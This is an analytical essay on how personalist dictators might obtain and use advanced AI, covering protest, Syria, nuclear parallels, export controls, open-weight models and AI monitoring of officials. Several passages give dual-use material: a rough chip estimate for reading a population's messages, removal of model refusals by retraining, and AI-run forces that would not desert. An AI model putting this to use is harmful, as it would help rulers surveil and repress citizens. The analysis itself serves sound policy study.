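Loyal security forces may deter protest as well as suppress it. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) compares a measure of each dictator's personal control over his security forces with the record of major, mainly nonviolent protest campaigns.

Such campaigns began in only 3.8 percent of the years of dictatorship studied. An increase of one standard deviation in personal control, roughly the difference between an average ruler and one well above average, lowered the chance of one starting in a given year by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. When people did protest, governments with more personalised forces repressed them more harshly, though the difference faded to about zero by a campaign's fifth year.

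A personalist ruler's favoured commanders have reason to defend him because they would lose heavily if he fell. After the uprisings that followed the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein created the Special Republican Guard under his son Qusay and filled it with fellow Sunnis, members of loyal tribes and men from his home region of Tikrit. He gave his Republican Guard forces better equipment and training than the regular army. The guardsmen could expect little from any successor, and only an American invasion ended the regime. Chin and colleagues accept that officers chosen for loyalty may be less competent, but dispersing unarmed crowds requires less skill than fighting another army.

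Favouring some units can alienate the rest. Chin and colleagues found that once a protest has begun, defections are more likely if the security forces are personalised. Usually only part of the force defects, so the outcome is more often stalemate or civil war than a peaceful transition. The political scientist Grundholm argues that protest is more likely to bring down personalist dictators than other dictators. It may help reconcile the two sets of results if fewer uprisings start against personalist rulers but those that do are more dangerous to them. Personalised forces also gave regimes no detectable protection against armed rebellion or coups by rival groups, and the estimates, if anything, suggest a higher risk of both.

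### Is personalism the cause?

Personalist rule is common in poor countries with weak parties and divided armies, where any government might be short-lived and end violently. Geddes and colleagues say their comparisons cannot settle whether personalist rule makes democracy less likely. The conditions that produce personalist rule may also hinder democracy, or personalist rule may damage the institutions a democracy would need.

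Personalist regimes are less often followed by democracy than dominant-party regimes, partly because of how they end. Fewer than one in five regimes that fell through coercion gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of the others. If only the way regimes ended mattered, democracy would follow about 31 percent of the time for a type of regime with 80 percent coerced endings, and about 42 percent of the time for one with 60 percent. That difference is 11 percentage points, while the actual gap between personalist and dominant-party regimes after 1990 was about 17. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods. Personalism may still be responsible for the violent endings themselves, because its rulers may have no safe way out.

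Chin and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of personalism by comparing each regime with itself at different times, which rules out fixed explanations such as a country's colonial history or the way the regime took power. In their main estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ruler's personal control of the security forces lowers the yearly chance of a transition to democracy by 2.2 or 2.3 percentage points. The average chance is only about 2 percent, so an effect that large would leave the typical dictatorship with no chance at all. When they let the end of the Cold War and other global shocks affect each country differently, the estimate fell to just under 1 percentage point, which is more believable and still large. The result also held when they added any of 40 other variables. They cannot fully rule out that rulers tighten their control when they see trouble coming,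 but a method designed to address that problem gave similar results.

The effect of personal rule on how long a regime lasts depends on what it replaces. *Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018), a later chapter of *How Dictatorships Work*, finds that personalisation lengthens the life of military regimes and shortens that of party-led ones. A likely reason is that juntas split easily, so a strongman can stabilise them, while a strong party is better at surviving than any one leader. The evidence that personalised security forces hinder democracy is fairly good, but there is less reason to think that personalism by itself explains why personalist regimes are short-lived.

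### Syria from 1963 to 2024

Syria's regime combined features of party, military and personalist rule, and it lasted 61 years, far longer than a typical personalist regime. Its rulers used nearly all the methods described above but still lost power.

Officers linked to the Ba'ath Party seized power in Syria in March 1963. Both the party and the army were badly divided, and the army had staged several coups since 1949. Hafez al-Assad, an air force officer from the Alawite minority, became defence minister in 1966. In November 1970 he ousted his main rival, Salah Jadid, and kept him in prison until Jadid's death in 1993. Assad purged and reorganised the party and gave relatives and fellow Alawites command of the most important units. *How Dictatorships Work* shows that Syria's personalism score was fairly low in the regime's early years and then rose quickly.

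Assad's brother Rifaat commanded one of the new forces, the Defence Companies, which helped crush an Islamist uprising in Hama in 1982, killing thousands. Two years later, while Assad was recovering from an illness, Rifaat deployed the same force in Damascus to try to take power. Assad confronted him and made him back down, then sent him abroad and broke up the force.

Assad died in 2000 and his son Bashar succeeded him. The personalism score fell, then rose again as Bashar consolidated his position. After mass protests began in March 2011, many conscripts and some officers deserted, and some of them formed rebel units. The favoured units, including the Fourth Division under Bashar's brother Maher, kept fighting. According to research cited by Chin and colleagues, the middle-ranking officers who stayed saw the protesters as a threat to themselves because their housing was tied to the army,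 many shared the ruling family's religious identity, and they had few contacts outside the military.

The protests turned into a civil war that Assad came close to losing. Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah sent fighters, and Russia began bombing his opponents in September 2015. By 2020 his government had recovered most of the country's large cities, but the economy was in ruins and ordinary soldiers could not live on their pay.

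On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked in northwestern Syria. Russia was busy fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. The rebels took Aleppo within days. On 4 December Assad ordered a 50 percent pay rise for career soldiers, but most of his army retreated or dispersed with little fighting. The rebels took Hama the next day and Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Russia.

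Bashar al-Assad survived mass protests and years of defections, and no coup removed him. He fell because his soldiers stopped fighting and his foreign protectors did not rescue him. Advanced AI might have kept his forces fighting. Armed machines that obeyed Assad would not have deserted over low pay, and if they had held Aleppo for a few weeks, his allies would have had time to respond. If Hafez al-Assad had had sole command of such a force in 1984, Rifaat would have had no soldiers to threaten him with.

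AI would have done less to reduce Assad's dependence on foreign protectors. His bankrupt government could not have built an automated army itself, so it would have needed Russia or Iran to supply one. The supplier could have withheld spare parts and software updates, or kept some control over the machines. Cheap automated weapons would also have helped the rebels, who had their own drones in 2024. A richer personalist ruler with capable engineers would depend less on foreign suppliers, if he could keep those engineers and obtain the chips they need.

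## Would personalist governments obtain advanced AI?

No dataset shows whether personalist governments are better or worse than others at obtaining advanced AI. The closest parallel that political scientists have measured is nuclear weapons, which also require money, scarce equipment and years of cooperation among scientists. Personalist rulers have been more likely than other leaders to start nuclear weapons programmes, but several of those programmes failed.

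### Who sought nuclear weapons

Early studies found that a country's political system had little effect on whether it sought nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks argued in *Making It Personal* (2014) that these studies missed the effect because they grouped all dictatorships together when comparing them with democracies. A personalist ruler has an unusual reason to want a bomb. A strong army might protect him from invasion, but its generals might overthrow him. A nuclear programme gives him a deterrent built by scientists, who are much less likely to stage a coup. He also has no party or junta to stop him if the programme brings sanctions or uses up money that others want.

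A draft of the article, Way and Weeks (2012), gives detailed results for 1946 to 2009. For the years up to 1999, Way and Weeks measured personalism with eight questions from Geddes's data, most of them close to the indicators in the later yearly index. This measure classifies Stalin and Mao, but not Khrushchev, as personalist. Historians disagree about when some nuclear programmes began, so Way and Weeks ran every test with two lists of start dates, one by Singh and Way and one by Jo and Gartzke.

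| Result | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Personalist years spent seeking nuclear weapons | 7% | 5.4% |
| Other years spent seeking them | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of seeking them in a given year, personalist relative to other | 5.0 times | 6.1 times |
| Yearly chance of starting a programme, personalist relative to other | 2.5 to 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.2 times |

The odds come from a regression that controls for the number of neighbouring countries, military and industrial capacity, income per person and the time since the country last sought nuclear weapons. It excludes economies too small to support a programme. Way and Weeks kept wars and alliances out of their main models because personalist rulers get into more wars, and controlling for a consequence of personalism would distort the estimate of its total effect. In simpler models that include more of the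 years after 2000, the odds are 11 or 25 times as high. This wide range suggests that a few countries and years strongly influence the result.

These odds also mix two things, because a country that fails slowly adds many years of seeking a bomb. Libya contributes more than thirty. To separate them, Way and Weeks estimated only the chance of starting a programme:

chance of starting in year t = baseline chance in year t × e^(βx)

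Here x is 1 for a personalist regime and 0 for any other, and e^β is the number in the last row of the table. If other governments have a 0.2 percent chance of starting a programme each year, and personalist governments have three times that chance, then over 20 years about 11 percent of personalist governments would start one, compared with about 4 percent of the others.

These estimates are imprecise because one list has only 17 starts and the other 15, and some are not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The link between personalism and seeking nuclear weapons remained when Way and Weeks left out North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Libya one at a time. Dictatorships without a personalist ruler were not detectably more or less likely than democracies to seek nuclear weapons, which supports the view that what matters is whether anyone can stop the leader.

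### Why Iraq and Libya failed

Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, counts 17 countries that launched dedicated nuclear weapons projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three succeeded, after about 17 years. Six failed, and Iran's project was unresolved when he wrote.

Hymans attributes most of the slowdown to management. He points out that international controls became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, at least twenty years after the slowdown began. In an interview with The Diplomat (2012), he described the later projects as mostly the work of "neo-patrimonial" states, in which politics and personal ties to the ruler override professional rules. Nuclear scientists need to argue, share results and admit mistakes, and they stop doing so when a mistake can send them to prison.

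In Iraq, Saddam Hussein put his top nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, under house arrest for objecting to the jailing of a colleague. He released Jafar to lead the nuclear programme after Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor in 1981. Hymans thinks the programme went well at first because the attack had angered the scientists, but that this ended when Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over. A Carnegie Endowment review of Hymans's work (2013) dates the start of the disruption to May 1987 and adds that Kamel abruptly dropped the existing uranium enrichment method in favour of gas centrifuges.

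Kamel asked the head of the centrifuge team, Mahdi Obeidi, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, so he said one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first test run. According to Hymans, Iraq spent $1 billion over ten years without producing any weapons-grade uranium.

Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, gives a different account of Iraq's nuclear programme. In 1985 its scientists promised Saddam an unspecified major breakthrough by 1990. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, and they blamed the delay on another agency, which Kamel ran. Saddam put Kamel in charge of the whole programme. Kamel threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays but never carried out the threat. He also broke Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help, and the programme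 began to progress. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

Hymans therefore blames too much coercion, while Braut-Hegghammer puts more weight on Saddam's inability to find out what his scientists were doing. He realised that they were not telling him everything but lacked the institutions to audit them, as Braut-Hegghammer explains in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016). Nobody can establish whether Iraq would have succeeded. But if Braut-Hegghammer is right, even a badly managed programme can get close to a weapon with enough money and foreign equipment.

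Libya never got close to building a nuclear weapon. Muammar Qaddafi had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s, and the country had too few scientists to dismiss those who stayed at home or took second jobs. Egyptian staff went on strike during Libya's 1977 conflict with Egypt and seem to have won better conditions. Libya bought everything the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan had to sell, but in 2003 inspectors found much of it still in packing crates. The staff had left some equipment unopened because they feared the unstable electricity would ruin it.

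Other personalist rulers did acquire nuclear weapons. Singh and Way list ten states that had done so by 2009. At least three did so under a ruler whom Way and Weeks count as personalist: the Soviet Union under Stalin, China under Mao and North Korea under Kim Jong Il. All three had large party bureaucracies. Stalin's physicists kept much of their professional independence, and Hymans argues that China's programme did well when the party kept Mao away from it. North Korea's first test, in 2006, largely failed, but by 2017 the country had tested a far more powerful weapon. These cases suggest that a personalist regime can complete a difficult technical project if its ruler has not wrecked the state that has to carry it out.

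### How far the parallel applies to AI

Personalist rulers' greater willingness to start a programme probably matters less for AI than for nuclear weapons. Few governments wanted nuclear weapons enough to accept the cost and the sanctions, but almost every government wants AI, which is useful in ordinary administration and can be bought by most countries without breaking a treaty. An unconstrained ruler can still move faster. For example, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years.

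The management failures are also easier to avoid, because a government can obtain AI without developing it. One of the five main routes is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

| Route | What the state needs | What outsiders can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Renting a model as an online service | Money and a connection | The whole service, within hours |
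| Hosting a foreign-run data centre | Land, electricity and a foreign government's approval | Operators, new chips and newer models |
| Running an open-weight model | Chips and a small team of engineers | New chips and later models |
| Distillation | Access to a stronger model, chips and skilled engineers | That access, and new chips |
| Developing frontier models | Vast numbers of chips, power, capital and leading researchers | New chips, and researchers who prefer to work elsewhere |

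A rented AI model is ready to use and its provider fixes any faults, whereas Libya had to assemble its centrifuges before it could use them. A ruler can also check a model more easily than Saddam Hussein could check a centrifuge programme, by having officials give it tasks whose answers they already know.

But a ruler who wants his own frontier model would face much the same problems as Saddam. He could not judge the researchers' work himself, and they would have reasons to exaggerate. He might also hire the wrong people. Hymans recalls that Juan Perón of Argentina put an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, in charge of his nuclear programme and wrongly announced in 1951 that Richter had achieved controlled fusion.

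Cost is a further obstacle. Way and Weeks cite an estimate that North Korea spent $700 million a year on nuclear weapons, nearly 2 percent of its output, which implies a total output of less than $40 billion a year. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs tens of billions of dollars, including chips. North Korea could starve its people to pay for a bomb, but even a ruler with total control of the budget could not pay for frontier AI from an economy that size.

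Researchers with rare skills can also leave, and a ruler may have to bargain with them. When Russian IT specialists began to emigrate after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government deferred their conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their companies from taxes (Gunitsky, 2026, *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*). A state still depends on engineers after it has obtained its AI.

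An AI model also loses its relative value faster than a nuclear weapon does. North Korea's weapons will still deter an invasion in ten years, but a ten-year-old model would be far behind those of other countries. A government therefore has to keep obtaining newer models, so it may need its suppliers for much longer than a nuclear state does.

### Buying capacity in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the money and electricity that poorer dictatorships lack. Both are family monarchies, so neither is a clear case of personalist rule, though Saudi Arabia has moved in that direction under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman.

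The United Arab Emirates announced plans in May 2025 for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, the campus's core is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Abu Dhabi-backed company G42 is developing with American partners. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, will supply the cluster. OpenAI and Oracle, American companies subject to American law, will operate it.

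Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later, the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain. In October 2026 Humain announced a programme with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, with larger deployments to follow from mid-2027. That is under 5 percent of the number originally planned, but it is a better guide to what Saudi Arabia will have soon. Nvidia said the same month that its plans for the region had not changed despite the conflict with Iran (Combs 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

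In July 2026, a US rule gave the Emirates much easier access to advanced AI chips (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, can now receive them without a licence. So can G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies that operate in the Emirates, among them OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Other Emirati companies still need a licence or a separate approval.

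Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Emirates is the only member of the new US export category outside the international export-control agreements. Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in that category. The rule's stated reasons are the Emirates' military and commercial ties with the United States, its help against Iran and its efforts to stop sensitive technology from leaking. They do not include how the Emirates governs its own people.

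The ruler could have more personal control over the chips that Emirati agencies may now buy than over the American-run cluster. OpenAI and Oracle, which run the cluster, could refuse a request from the ruler or report it to Washington. The armed forces can run their own chips with their own staff, so no American operator would see what they do with them.

### Russia under sanctions

Russia has a more established scientific base than the Gulf states and can develop its own models, but it lacks advanced chips and does not produce them. Charter 97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026), an account of a Reuters report, says Russian supercomputers run on outdated processors. Vladimir Putin acknowledged at a conference in Moscow in November 2026 that electricity shortages were also holding the industry back.

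Some chips still reach Russia despite sanctions. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that at least 300 companies had sent Russia $108 million worth of Nvidia products, according to *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026). RBC-Ukraine reports in *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* that these purchases were made since the full-scale invasion of 2022.

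For frontier AI, this is a small amount. If Russia had spent all of it on data-centre chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each, it could have bought 3,600, about a tenth of the 35,000 the US authorised for the Gulf. The real number must be lower, because the total includes small Jetson modules, which manufacturers build into robots and other devices. Investigators have found Jetson modules in the wreckage of Russian weapons in Ukraine. Smuggling therefore seems to have helped Russia's weapons more than its chance of training a leading model.

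Russia can still control the AI it has. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* (2026) describes a new law that puts domestic models under state control and Moscow's desire to export the same approach. Of the four steps from AI to lasting personal power, Russia is weak at the first, obtaining advanced AI, but may be strong at the second, controlling it. The Emirates is better at obtaining AI, but its rulers share control with American companies, at least at Stargate.

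### Surveillance systems in poorer states

Poorer personalist governments can buy AI surveillance tools too. Yoweri Museveni has ruled Uganda since 1986, and in 2019 the Ugandan police confirmed that they had bought a $126 million camera network with facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that year that Huawei employees had also helped Ugandan security officers break into the communications of the opposition politician Bobi Wine, which Huawei denied.

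Uganda could use the cameras without developing facial recognition or training a large group of specialists, because the supplier could install and maintain the equipment. The purchase therefore avoided the problem that defeated Libya's nuclear programme, although the system does only one narrow task and is far from advanced AI. Dergacheva (2026), in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, describes authoritarian governments as creating a market for such systems.

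US chip controls would not necessarily stop Uganda from buying more. According to the Federal Register, the Commerce Department enforces its licence requirement for the most advanced chips only for certain groups of countries, mainly those that raise national-security or missile concerns or are under a US arms embargo, with special provisions for the Emirates. Uganda is in none of these groups. The department also requires a licence for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country or Macau. According to the legal website Mondaq, this applies wherever the company receives the chips. A Chinese company would therefore need a licence to put them in a Ugandan data centre, but it could install Chinese chips instead.

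### What suppliers can withhold

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would have to shut off both models for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available.

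Anthropic understood the government to be concerned that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find too. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Anthropic restored the remaining access on 30 June. It also promised federal authorities early access to its future leading models to test them for weaknesses.

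The order showed that a government can cut off a rented model almost at once, without proving anything about the users who lose it, although it lasted only 18 days and was not aimed at any dictator. A security service that relied on such a model to sort intercepted messages would have needed a replacement that evening. It could have switched to an older model or another company's, so the loss would have been serious only if the newest models did something the others could not.

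Withholding chips works more slowly, because the chips a state already owns keep working until they fail. The harm comes when the state can't get the next generation. The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) describes a November 2026 halt under controls meant to stop Chinese companies from using AI technology in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. So a government can lose its chip supply because of a dispute between its supplier and someone else.

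Suppliers that run data centres abroad have both kinds of leverage, since they control the staff and software as well as future deliveries. The licence-free approval for the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department acts. If the two have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it.

### Can outsiders restrain a personalist ruler?

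Foreign suppliers could in principle refuse to cooperate with a personalist ruler, which domestic courts and parties cannot do. In practice, the United States has used its chip controls mainly to keep technology from rivals, especially China. The Emirates has better access than Saudi Arabia, and Russia has almost none, because of their relations with Washington rather than how far each ruler dominates his country. A foreign supplier may therefore strengthen a personalist ruler who is allied with the United States.

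Even a ruler friendly with the United States has reason to worry about losing access to advanced AI, since relations may sour under his successors or a new American president. Bills before Congress in late 2026, including the Chip Security Act, would tighten export controls. Personalist rulers may also be especially vulnerable to a cutoff. Escribà-Folch and Wright, cited by Way and Weeks, found that sanctions are more likely to destabilise personalist dictators than party or military ones, perhaps because personalists depend more on foreign money to reward supporters. But their research covered sanctions in general, and nobody has tested whether losing AI would have the same effect.

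Gunitsky points out that rulers have often preferred foreign guards. Byzantine emperors employed the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor to form a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. Foreign guards have few ties to local rivals. By the same reasoning, a ruler might trust OpenAI's engineers more than his own generals, because OpenAI has no candidate to replace him. Relying on OpenAI would reduce his risk of a domestic plot but make him more vulnerable to US government decisions.

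AI companies can put conditions in their contracts, such as a ban on using a model for mass surveillance. Bove reports that Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A company that refuses its own government could also refuse a foreign one. But it would have to know how the customer was using its models, which is difficult if they run on secret military computers. A rich customer could also threaten to switch to a less demanding supplier.

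### How open-weight models weaken these checks

Once a government has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall it. The developer can attach conditions to the licence, but a security service can ignore them, and its engineers can remove many of the model's built-in refusals with further training. Distillation is less reliable, because the government needs continued access to the stronger model and engineers who can produce a good copy. If it works, the government can keep using the copy after the supplier cuts it off.

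Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. An open-weight model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, holds 80 gigabytes, so 13 chips could store the model and 16 would leave memory for processing text. Suppose these 16 chips could process 10,000 words a second, a speed invented for illustration, or 864 million a day. A security service processing 1,000 words a day from each of 10 million people would then need 12 such sets, or 192 chips.

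Judging by the value of the Nvidia products that have reached Russia, a sanctioned state could smuggle in enough chips to read its population's messages. Export controls are therefore much better at preventing a state from developing frontier AI than at preventing this surveillance. They would also limit a ruler who wanted AI to do most of the state's work, since running millions of AI workers all day would require many more chips.

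Open-weight models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, which gives suppliers of closed models some continuing leverage, depending on the task. A ruler who wants to defend his networks against a stronger state's hackers may need the latest model, while one who wants to search citizens' messages for signs of a protest may be content with an old one. If open-weight models reach the level of advanced AI, even a government like Uganda's could obtain it without developing its own. The government would still need officials who could connect the model to police files and tax records and notice when it was wrong, and a ruler who had dismantled his ministries, as Qaddafi did, might not have them.

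## Can AI replace the officials a ruler depends on?

A ruler can use capable AI to depend less on officials. Personalist rulers have a particular reason to want this, because they need able people to run the state, but able people are also more dangerous if they turn against the ruler. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. AI might ease it by helping the ruler watch officials, or remove it by doing their jobs.

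### Why rulers hire mediocre officials

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built the first formal model of the trade-off. In their model, an enemy of the ruler tempts his vizier, or chief minister, to betray him. An able vizier can judge how likely the enemy is to win, and so when to switch sides. A mediocre vizier can't tell a strong enemy from a weak one, so he stays loyal for fear of severe punishment if he joins an enemy who then loses. A ruler who feels vulnerable may therefore prefer the mediocre vizier. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin compares the model to the toy model of the atom in school physics, which gives a rough idea of how something works but is often no use for precise forecasts.

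An able official may also have better prospects after the ruler falls. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models a subordinate who decides how loyal to be, knowing that a later ruler might hire him. In the model, less competent subordinates are more loyal. Rulers who care a lot about economic performance hire abler people and lose power sooner, while rulers who give more weight to the future hire incompetent people more often. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* similarly argues that competent armies have little reason to save the ruler because they often survive a change of regime.

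*A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, by Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja, argues that when a deputy might seize power himself, some rulers do best without one. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* gives the example of Idi Amin, who had no regular right-hand man in eight years of rule and often served as his own defence minister. Stalin had a deputy, Vyacheslav Molotov, who was competent but not brilliant. Kemal Atatürk was capable enough himself to rely on İsmet İnönü, a gifted diplomat and strategist, for most of his fifteen years in power.

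In this model, a ruler is likely to go without a deputy if he is incompetent or if holding power is very lucrative. An AI deputy that could not take his place would probably be most valuable to a ruler like Amin, who trusted nobody as a deputy.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how monitoring and replacement could affect rulers differently. All its numbers are illustrative. A ruler chooses how competent an official to appoint, on a scale c from 0 to 1. The official's work is worth vc to him. The chance of betrayal is kc², so it rises faster than competence does, and betrayal costs the ruler L:

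payoff = vc − kc²L

The payoff is highest when c = v/(2kL), provided that this is no more than 1. If v = 10 and k = 0.5, a ruler who would lose 20 if betrayed should appoint an official with a competence of 0.5. The official's work is worth 5 and the average loss from betrayal is 2.5, so the payoff is 2.5. A ruler who would lose 40 should choose a competence of only 0.25, for a payoff of 1.25.

Personalist rulers probably have more to lose than party leaders, since they more often end up exiled, jailed or dead after losing office. Repression can raise the stakes further. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin model a dictator who reduces the immediate threat by repressing people but then has more to fear if he falls. He therefore chooses officials more for loyalty and less for competence, which makes his decisions worse.

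Suppose AI monitoring makes betrayal harder and halves k. Or suppose AI replaces the official, works as well as the best human and never betrays the ruler. Such an AI is worth the full 10.

| | Ruler who would lose 20 | Ruler who would lose 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Official's competence without AI | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Chance of betrayal without AI | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Payoff without AI | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Official's competence with monitoring | 1 | 0.5 |
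| Chance of betrayal with monitoring | 25% | 6.3% |
| Gain from monitoring | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Gain from perfect replacement | 7.5 | 8.75 |

Monitoring doubles the chance of betrayal in this example, because each ruler uses the extra protection to hire a more capable official. If rulers kept the same officials, monitoring would halve the chance. Monitoring could therefore make a dictatorship more competent without making its ruler safer.

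The ruler with more to lose gains less from monitoring but more from perfect replacement. Replacement is unlikely to be perfect, however, because somebody has to run the AI. If the remaining engineers betray the ruler with probability q, and he loses the same L when they do, replacement is worth 10 − qL. The ruler with more to lose then gains 8.75 − 40q and the other gains 7.5 − 20q, so the first gains less if the chance of betrayal is above 6.25 percent. Above about 22 percent, he would do better with no AI, while the other ruler would still benefit until the chance reached 37.5 percent.

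### Watching officials

Officials have some autonomy partly because a ruler can't see everything they do. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that this lets civil servants resist abuses of power by working slowly, leaking or refusing to cooperate. AI tools can now merge and analyse records that used to be kept in separate systems, which lets illiberal leaders identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. Nagawa wants governments to update the laws that protect officials' autonomy. No court in a personalist regime could enforce such laws against the ruler, so they would help mainly in countries where a leader still faces other checks.

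Gunitsky, who wrote a *Foreign Affairs* article on the subject with the security expert Bruce Schneier, points out that AI also appeals to rulers as a way to monitor officials. Rulers have traditionally used informants, who have interests of their own. An AI system can flag a change in an official's spending or meeting schedule without an informant.

China used an AI system called Zero Trust to detect embezzlement and nepotism among officials by cross-referencing more than 150 government databases. According to Chen, in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, it helped catch 8,721 officials, although only 30 counties and cities used it in a country with more than 2,800 counties and districts. The officials under surveillance objected, and local governments began to abandon the system in 2019.

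People also stayed involved in each case. A researcher who had worked on the system said it usually identified the right person but was not very good at explaining how, so a human had to work closely with it. Futurism also quoted a comment that humans always made the final decision.

The end of Zero Trust is evidence that officials can obstruct a local experiment, but weaker evidence that they could stop a ruler who insisted, because the central government later promoted other AI tools. In early 2026, eight Chinese agencies told authorities to use AI to look for bid-rigging in public tenders and to supervise the committees that award them, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. A year earlier, investigators in Zhejiang province had detained Feng Jiang, who managed state assets, after AI flagged possible misconduct in several projects. Feng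 had taken bribes from bidders to pay off committee members, and a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. A local investigator told state television that there were too many tenders for people to examine every one.

Language models have made such work faster. RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* describes how investigators in the city of Suihua used the Chinese model DeepSeek to find old-age subsidies still going to three dead people. In another case, the model took 72 hours to trace bribes through 20 shell companies, a job that would have taken three months by hand. Neither account gives the number of honest officials the software wrongly flagged.

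The party's discipline inspectors run much of this monitoring, so the monitoring strengthens an institution as well as Xi. In a more personalist regime, the watchers would report to the ruler himself, and he might not want to stop corruption, since many rulers reward followers with opportunities to steal. Such a ruler would gain more from keeping evidence on each follower and using it only against those who became a threat. RSIS names a former justice minister, an agriculture minister and a head of national sport among the Chinese officials accused of political disloyalty as well as corruption.

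Disloyalty is probably harder to detect than bribery, since a bribe often leaves a traceable payment and a plot may leave only private conversations. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out that any predictive system needs a threshold for action. With a low threshold, the regime punishes many innocent people and causes a backlash, but raising it means missing real threats.

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 officials are plotting, and a system identifies 90 percent of the plotters but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 90 plotters and 999 loyal officials. If the ruler dismisses everyone it flags, he loses about 11 loyal officials for every plotter and gives the remaining officials a reason to fear him. If he orders an investigation, he still has to rely on the investigators.

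### Plans to replace officials

Replacing officials with AI appeals to rulers because a machine has no career, family or conscience. Gunitsky quotes Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, who said that some of its presenters did not exist, so they needed no salary and the police would not search their homes. Such presenters also won't protest on air the way Marina Ovsyannikova did when she carried an anti-war sign onto a Russian news broadcast soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

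According to Gunitsky, the Russian minister for digital development suggested in 2025 that AI might do the jobs of half or slightly more of all civil servants. This is a claim about what AI could do, not evidence that Russia has replaced many civil servants.

The United Arab Emirates has gone further. In November 2026 its Cabinet approved a strategy for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It also approved FedAI, a shared platform where ministries can build and run these agents. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among the first 17 partners.

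The UAE aims to hand half of its government operations to AI agents within two years, but this does not mean replacing half of its staff. Huda Al Hashimi, an official involved in the programme, described its approach as "Human leads, AI enables" (ANI, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). The government is also training more than 80,000 employees to work with agents (Ata, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, 2026). An official who supervises ten agents can still leak or refuse an order, and may do more damage than before because he controls more of the work.

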